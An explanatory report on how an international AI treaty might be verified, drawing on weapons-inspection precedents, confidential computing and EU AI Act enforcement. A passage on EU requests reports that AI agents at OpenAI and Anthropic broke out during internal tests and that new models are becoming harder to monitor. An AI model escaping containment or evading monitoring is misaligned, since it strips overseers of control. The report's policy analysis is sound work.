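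The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Many of the chemicals used in pesticides, inks and plastics can also be used to make poison gas, so the convention's inspectorate in The Hague visits about 240 commercial plants in a normal year. Vaynman and Volpe report that companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets. At plants that handle the less dangerous listed chemicals, for example, inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours.

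The inspectors can also set the software that analyses a sample to report only chemicals relevant to the convention. A company's secret ingredient won't appear in the results if the convention doesn't cover it.

Members may also demand a challenge inspection at almost any site in another member's territory. The host can then use managed access, which at a military base might mean removing papers, covering equipment, switching off computers and letting inspectors enter only some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. Britain rehearsed such visits at its own military sites before the convention was complete.

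No member has ever formally requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has not been tested in a real dispute between enemies over a secret base. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspected state has a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

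The United States added its own protections. When the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, it required that no sample leave the country for analysis. It also required a warrant whenever an owner refuses entry, and set stricter grounds for the warrant in a challenge inspection than in a routine one. A 1998 law put these rules into effect and let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

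The warrant rule does the least harm, because the convention already lets a host respect its constitutional limits on searches. The rule on samples protects formulas, but other countries would have to accept that any laboratory analysis will happen in the United States. The president's power to refuse is much more damaging. The convention contains no such exception, and if every member claimed one, challenge inspections would reach only the sites that their owners were willing to show.

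American companies have nevertheless admitted routine inspectors for decades, so an inspection system can work while strictly protecting secrets. AI inspections would add a staffing problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that arms-control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service. An AI inspector who left after seven years inside rival laboratories would be very valuable to any of them, so a treaty might need to restrict where inspectors work next.

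### Why biology was harder

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating an additional agreement under which they would declare certain laboratories and factories and admit visitors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks broke up. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would endanger business secrets and research on defence against germ weapons.

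Biological inspections can miss a weapons programme and still expose a company's secrets. As Daley notes, citing Vaynman and Volpe, the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents. A weapons programme could also destroy a small stock of germs before inspectors arrived and grow more afterwards, so finding nothing proves little. A company's secret may be the microbe itself, and a thief who takes a few living cells can grow more. A chemical sample is usually much less revealing. Model weights carry the same risk as living cells because a thief can copy them too.

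Daley thinks this physical problem is only part of the explanation, because the members also quarrelled over export controls. The secrecy that protects defence research can also keep other members from checking that it is defensive. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment on open sale. American officials called both projects defensive, which may be true, but this was also the kind of work that other members would most have wanted to ask about.

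### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. The United States was meanwhile trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999 American officials told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the teams.

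Inspectors had good reason to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, so an inspector could hardly learn how the programmes were hidden without learning how he was guarded. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

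Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, though suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years. Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that there would have been no war if inspections had not threatened the regime. The United States had supported Saddam's removal as a matter of policy since 1998, and a report that Iraq had no such weapons might not have changed that.

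The UN learned from the scandal. The new inspectorate it set up in December 1999 employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but did not want to give them information in return. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral inspector can protect secrets, but only if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep spies out. An AI inspectorate that depended on American or Chinese engineers for its expertise would find both difficult.

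### What chip-use records could reveal

A log of computing use can reveal a lot, even though it seems much less intrusive than a tour of a palace. Suppose a laboratory with 50,000 chips reports how many chip-hours it spends on training each day. The total is low and irregular for months, then rises to 1.2 million a day and stays there for 58 days. Anyone who reads the log can see that the laboratory was using all its chips and when the run ended. At the speed assumed earlier, the run took about 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor could use the dates to guess when the new model will go on sale.

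An army has more to lose from inspection. Daley lists what a monitor might learn from chip inventories, network traffic and usage records, including how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites support national-security work. Even a list of breakdowns shows how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these facts with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. It could also store the records and analyse them again in ten years with better AI.

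Daley therefore wants monitoring to have a property he calls filterability. It should be possible to separate the information needed to verify compliance with the treaty from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore whatever else they see would not be enough.

The simplest filter reports only whether a run stayed below the agreed limit, but inspectors could defeat it by asking repeatedly with a different limit each time. For a run that used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to estimate the total to within about 4 per cent. A treaty should therefore fix the question in advance and restrict how often anyone may ask it.

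### What exists and what remains a design

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar filter. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure parts from a nuclear weapon behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or a red light. The three never used it for actual inspections. Any such equipment has to satisfy both the host, who fears that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors, who fear that the host has rigged it to show green.

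Confidential computing applies the same idea to data. A program runs in a sealed part of a processor, and the processor issues a signed statement of which program it is running. An agreed program could read a laboratory's records and release only the answer. Chip makers already sell this technology, including in Nvidia's H100. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracted its secret keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the keys, an attacker can forge the signed statements. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not trust the servers' owner not to do this, as a bank that rents computers usually can, because the owner is the party they are checking.

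The jointly verified data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues would deal with this by letting both governments check the hardware and guard the building, but nobody has built one. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which needs no new technology. This separation would help most with commercial data centres, because inspectors could enter them without passing through a military base. If the limit also applied to armies, military data centres would still need some form of check.

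| Method | What people have shown | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor at a missile factory | It worked under a treaty between rivals | That anything similar can follow a digital file |
| Restricted chemical analysis | Inspectors use it at private plants | That it has an equivalent for computer code |
| Power sensors on AI chips | They recognised training on single chips in a laboratory | That they work across a large site whose owner is trying to evade them |
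| Confidential computing | Customers can buy it, and it keeps out many remote intruders | That it withstands a state that owns the machines |
| Jointly verified data centre | Researchers have published designs | That two rival states can build one and trust it |

Daley also mentions recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. This is a useful start, but he calls it conjecture that a whole system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would cover only what the inspected party hands over, and intelligence agencies would continue to use their own methods.

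### Planning for the worst case

Negotiators who demanded proof against every possible leak and evasion would never sign an agreement. Panda and James McKeon, both experienced in nuclear policy, warned AI researchers in September 2026 that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They also argued that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although technology limited it too.

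Daley describes a cycle that can develop when a state fears spying. The state restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, and the fear of spying grows. He proposes that the two sides agree beforehand which evasions to test for, have independent experts repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results are. New demands for access would then need evidence. Politicians could still exaggerate, but it would be easier to expose them.

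Harack and colleagues assumed unfavourable conditions because pessimism is still useful to engineers. These assumptions become a problem when governments treat them as a minimum standard for signing an agreement and reject a sensor that detects most violations because it would miss some.

How far to follow Panda and McKeon depends on how much harm one missed violation could do. A single small underground explosion in 1963 would hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers. A state that wants only a warning of its rival's progress, as in Daley's agreement, can tolerate some missed violations. MIRI's researchers think one secret training project could kill everyone, so they have good reason to keep the worst case in mind for a ban on superintelligence. But a state that rejects imperfect inspection may end up with no inspection, which makes a secret project easier to hide.

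### Limiting inspection or refusing it

Secrecy justifies limiting inspections of most of a commercial developer's work, but not refusing them. Chemical companies have tolerated visits more intrusive than counting chips or installing power sensors. A developer has a much stronger case for refusing to hand over a model's weights, because nobody has shown that the available protections would stop a state from stealing them.

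As the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests, a host that withholds one kind of access should offer other evidence of compliance. A laboratory might, for instance, refuse to show its training code but accept sensors on its power cables. If it rejects every method and proposes none, outsiders can reasonably suspect that it is hiding more than trade secrets. Refusal is not proof, however, because a host may have security reasons that it cannot safely explain. In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein could not reveal which of his palaces were badly guarded without putting himself at risk.

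Military sites are harder to inspect without exposing secrets. If a rule requires inspectors to examine what a military model can do, a government can reasonably refuse to let a rival's officials do this for now, because the filters that might protect its secrets exist only as designs. The parties could exempt military sites, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground nuclear tests. But nuclear testing then moved underground and became routine, and AI developers might move their largest training runs into exempt military data centres. Switching off the chips as a last resort would also protect the secrets, but few armies would accept it.

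None of these limits protects a secret that is itself the violation. If Norland had agreed not to build systems that attack hospitals, its ministry could fairly ask inspectors to stay away from its network defences, but not to overlook the hacking model they had come to find.

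## What has happened when inspection was refused

Norland's ministry would presumably turn the inspectors away, and its neighbours would have to decide how to interpret the refusal. No one has yet been asked to accept an international AI inspection, but several states have refused nuclear inspectors, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine AI companies that withhold information or access.

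### How nuclear safeguards work

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must make a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state first declares all its nuclear material. Each plant then keeps an itemised list of the type, amount, form and location of everything it holds.

Inspectors compare the list with the plant's books, count the items, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory. If a plant started with 300 kilograms of plutonium, received 50 and shipped 40, it should have 310. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a measurement error of 3 per cent, about 9 kilograms here, could hide the loss of that much.

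Seals and cameras help close that gap. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records anyone who moves it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or only two or three per facility on average. How often inspectors come depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

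Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from them. In response, the Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and factories for items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already working at the site. They can wipe surfaces to look for microscopic traces of undeclared material. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

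### Which tools carry over to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The agency draws on states' reports, its own inspectors' findings, and outside information such as news and satellite images, and reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec attributes much of the agency's success to comparing these sources, since a state that falsifies one still has to make the others agree.

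She discusses three tools in detail and rates how feasible each would be for AI.

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, patents, research and chip shipments | High | Hardly anyone |
| Voluntary reports | Developers publish extra data on computing use, incidents and audits | Medium | Each developer |
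| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Any government that declines to create a body with power to demand it |

The last column is an inference from her account. The easiest tools to copy appear to be the ones that least resemble inspection. Researchers could build the database without anyone's consent, and the IAEA's own version takes little work. Software collects new items twice a day, and each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day checking them. But a database would seldom reveal a secret training run. The hardware list would be much more useful to an inspector, but Krawec rates it low because no authority exists to require it. A national government could require one from its own companies sooner.

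Nuclear inspection relies partly on physical evidence that has no equivalent in a data centre. Plutonium removed from a store still exists somewhere, and processing it leaves traces that a laboratory can date years later. A chip used for two months on a banned training run looks the same as one used for translation. Inspectors who arrive late would depend on logs, which the operator can delete, or on sensors installed beforehand. An operator that refused inspection for only a few months could therefore destroy more evidence about AI than about plutonium.

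### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over three years and might have more than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored nuclear waste, which would have helped settle the question. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

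North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it took effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA seals and cameras, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, so refusing inspection did not lead directly to a bomb. The bargain achieved more than the demand for access had, but inspectors never visited the two waste sites the IAEA had asked to inspect.

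In late 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. It had imposed none when the inspectors left. By 2017 North Korea had tested five more devices.

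The safeguards had given good warning. Laboratory samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false, and almost four years before the test, the broken seals showed that the freeze was over. But other governments could not agree on how to respond. China, North Korea's main trading partner, opposed sanctions in 2003, and an attack would have put millions of South Koreans at risk from North Korean artillery.

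### Iran

Iran's dispute over access began in 2002, when an exile group revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022, but inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants.

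On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September it agreed to terms for new inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

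In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, but they have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

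The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of it is left or where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

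The strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and in October 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants. But because of the strikes, the agency lost track of the stockpile. Iran could now argue that inspection had not protected it and that a list of sites would help the next attacker. Other governments may remember this argument when they are asked to register their data centres.

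### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret while staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed in 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. It admitted inspectors that autumn without telling them what its enriched uranium had been for. De Klerk revealed the bombs to parliament only in March 1993.

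South Africa then invited the agency to go anywhere and talk to anyone who had worked on the programme. Officials had shredded many of the weapon designs, but the enrichment plant's daily operating records survived. Inspectors used them to work out how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made, and compared the result with what South Africa still had. They also watched workers make the two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The agency found no sign that South Africa had kept any bombs or left any material undeclared.

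The case shows that a government with nothing left to hide can persuade sceptics, even after years of lying, if it has kept good records. It doesn't show that outsiders can force a state to be so open, because the government had decided to disarm before it opened its records. Soviet influence in the region was fading, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the country wanted to end its isolation.

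South Africa could weigh its uranium, but an AI company that claims to have deleted a dangerous model cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. Records could show how many chip-hours the company had used and which models it had trained, which is a reason to require such records before anyone suspects a violation.

### The EU's powers over AI companies

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to an inspection system for AI companies backed by penalties. It covers providers, wherever they are based, that put general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has enforced these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

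Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. Article 93 allows it to require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for refusing information or access even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

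Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, this access may include a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level open to the company's own employees. The Commission can also tell the company to stop logging what the evaluators do. OpenAI's invited assessors have no comparable rights.

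The Commission also chooses the evaluators. It must consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, and the company can object if the expert is not independent. If Halvard sold its freight planner in the EU, its managers could object to an inspector who worked for a competitor, but not to inspection itself. None of the three articles lets officials enter a company's offices unannounced, so the power is closer to a compulsory audit than to a challenge inspection.

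### Requests and replies since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

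The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which makes their legal force a little confusing. Under the Act's rules for certain other AI systems, nobody has to answer a "simple" request. For general-purpose models, however, the provider "shall supply the information requested" under Article 91, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission privately about their models' summer break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies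 had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Both companies replied. In December the Commission was still assessing their answers and had "only sent requests for information", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Neither company has had to pay a fine over the incidents so far.

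Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts some research, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a fine might bring American retaliation.

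The companies' cooperation is encouraging, but answering a questionnaire is a much smaller concession than handing over a model's weights. The usefulness of the answers also depends heavily on what the companies choose to write. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

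### Markets, chips and foreign armies

The Commission can put this pressure on American companies without a treaty because those companies want European customers. A company might accept a fine of 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, about 11 days' revenue, to protect an important secret. It would lose more by withdrawing its models from Europe, about 73 days' revenue every year if Europeans accounted for a fifth of its sales.

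This leverage has limits even over companies. A developer can keep a model off the European market and continue to train it in Texas. It could also use the model internally for research, and Europeans would then share the danger without being able to threaten the company's sales. If the US government forbade the company to hand over its weights, the EU would be punishing it for obeying its own government.

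Norland's defence ministry has no European customers, turnover or product to recall, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Foreign governments can more plausibly influence an army through what it buys. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting only states with certified safety rules import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A chip embargo would therefore be easier to organise than a nuclear one. It would do little about chips Norland already owned, though these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

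### Response times and training runs

Withholding chips takes time to work, and so does nearly every other response to a refusal.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Expulsion of inspectors, December 2002 | First Security Council sanctions, October 2006 | Nearly 4 years |
| Iran | Suspension of cooperation, July 2025 | Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 14 months |
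| Temu, an online retailer | EU inspection, December 2025 | Formal accusation of obstruction, July 2026 | Nearly 8 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Disclosure of the break-ins, July 2026 | Expected start of formal proceedings, December 2026 or January 2027 | 5 to 6 months |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Start on 50,000 H100s | End | About 58 days |
| The same run | Start on 500,000 H100s | End | Less than 6 days |

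The Commission alleges that Temu withheld records during an unannounced inspection in Ireland under a law on foreign subsidies (Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius, 2026). In the EU proceedings against the two AI developers, the companies would be entitled to at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings. That is fair to them, but a large cluster could complete the example run three times in that period.

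The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nuclear cases, because North Korea still had to separate plutonium and build a device after it expelled inspectors. The IAEA sets its detection goals by how long such work takes, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. To catch the run on 500,000 chips halfway through, it would have to check computing logs about every three days and be able to stop the run almost immediately.

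In an urgent case, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a ban on putting a model on the market. Such a ban could stop a dangerous product from reaching customers, but it would not stop the training.

Preparations for a training run may give more warning than the run itself. Belfield observes that companies train their most capable models only once or twice a year, after much planning. They need a site, a power supply and tens of thousands of chips, which take months or years to assemble. According to the European Commission, EU rules already require providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. If governments waited for a refusal during a run before discussing sanctions, they would usually be too late. They would do better to agree in advance on the consequences of refusing to declare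 a site or keep records.

### When refusal is evidence

How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how much more often guilty states refuse than honest ones. In an invented example, 10 of 100 states are breaking an AI treaty, and 9 of those 10 refuse an inspection. If 27 of the 90 honest states also refuse because they fear spies, a quarter of the refusers are guilty. If better protection for secrets reduced the number of honest refusers to 9, half of the refusers would be guilty. Protecting secrets therefore also helps inspectors, because honest states have less reason to refuse and a refusal becomes stronger evidence of guilt.

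North Korea's refusal in 1993 was strong evidence of concealment because the agency already had samples that contradicted the country's declaration, and had asked to see the two sites most likely to explain them. North Korea called the sites military, but that did not account for the plutonium. Iran's refusal in 2026 is harder to interpret. Its enemies had bombed the places that inspectors want to see, so even a government that had diverted nothing might keep them out. Libnanews describes the inability to verify as a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. That inability is still dangerous, because if Iran did divert material, nobody might notice in time. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also had reasons to obstruct inspectors that had nothing to do with hidden weapons.

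Admitting inspectors does not prove a state's innocence either. South Africa let inspectors count its uranium for well over a year before disclosing that it had made nuclear bombs. North Korea kept its declared nuclear plants frozen while American officials believed it was enriching uranium elsewhere.

A legislature can avoid some of this guesswork by making refusal itself an offence. The Commission's accusation against Temu concerns missing documents, so the Commission does not need to prove that the company received illegal subsidies. Article 101 works the same way for AI models. If Halvard still refused after Suden had replaced the biased inspector, Suden could fine it without deciding whether the freight planner was dangerous.

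Norland has no such duty, and its refusal alone would show very little, since most armies would keep foreigners away from their computers. Its neighbours would learn more from whether it offered another check, such as power sensors or a visit by a neutral state. If it had just bought 50,000 chips it could not explain and offered no other check, they would have good reason to stop selling it chips, though they still would not know what it was training.
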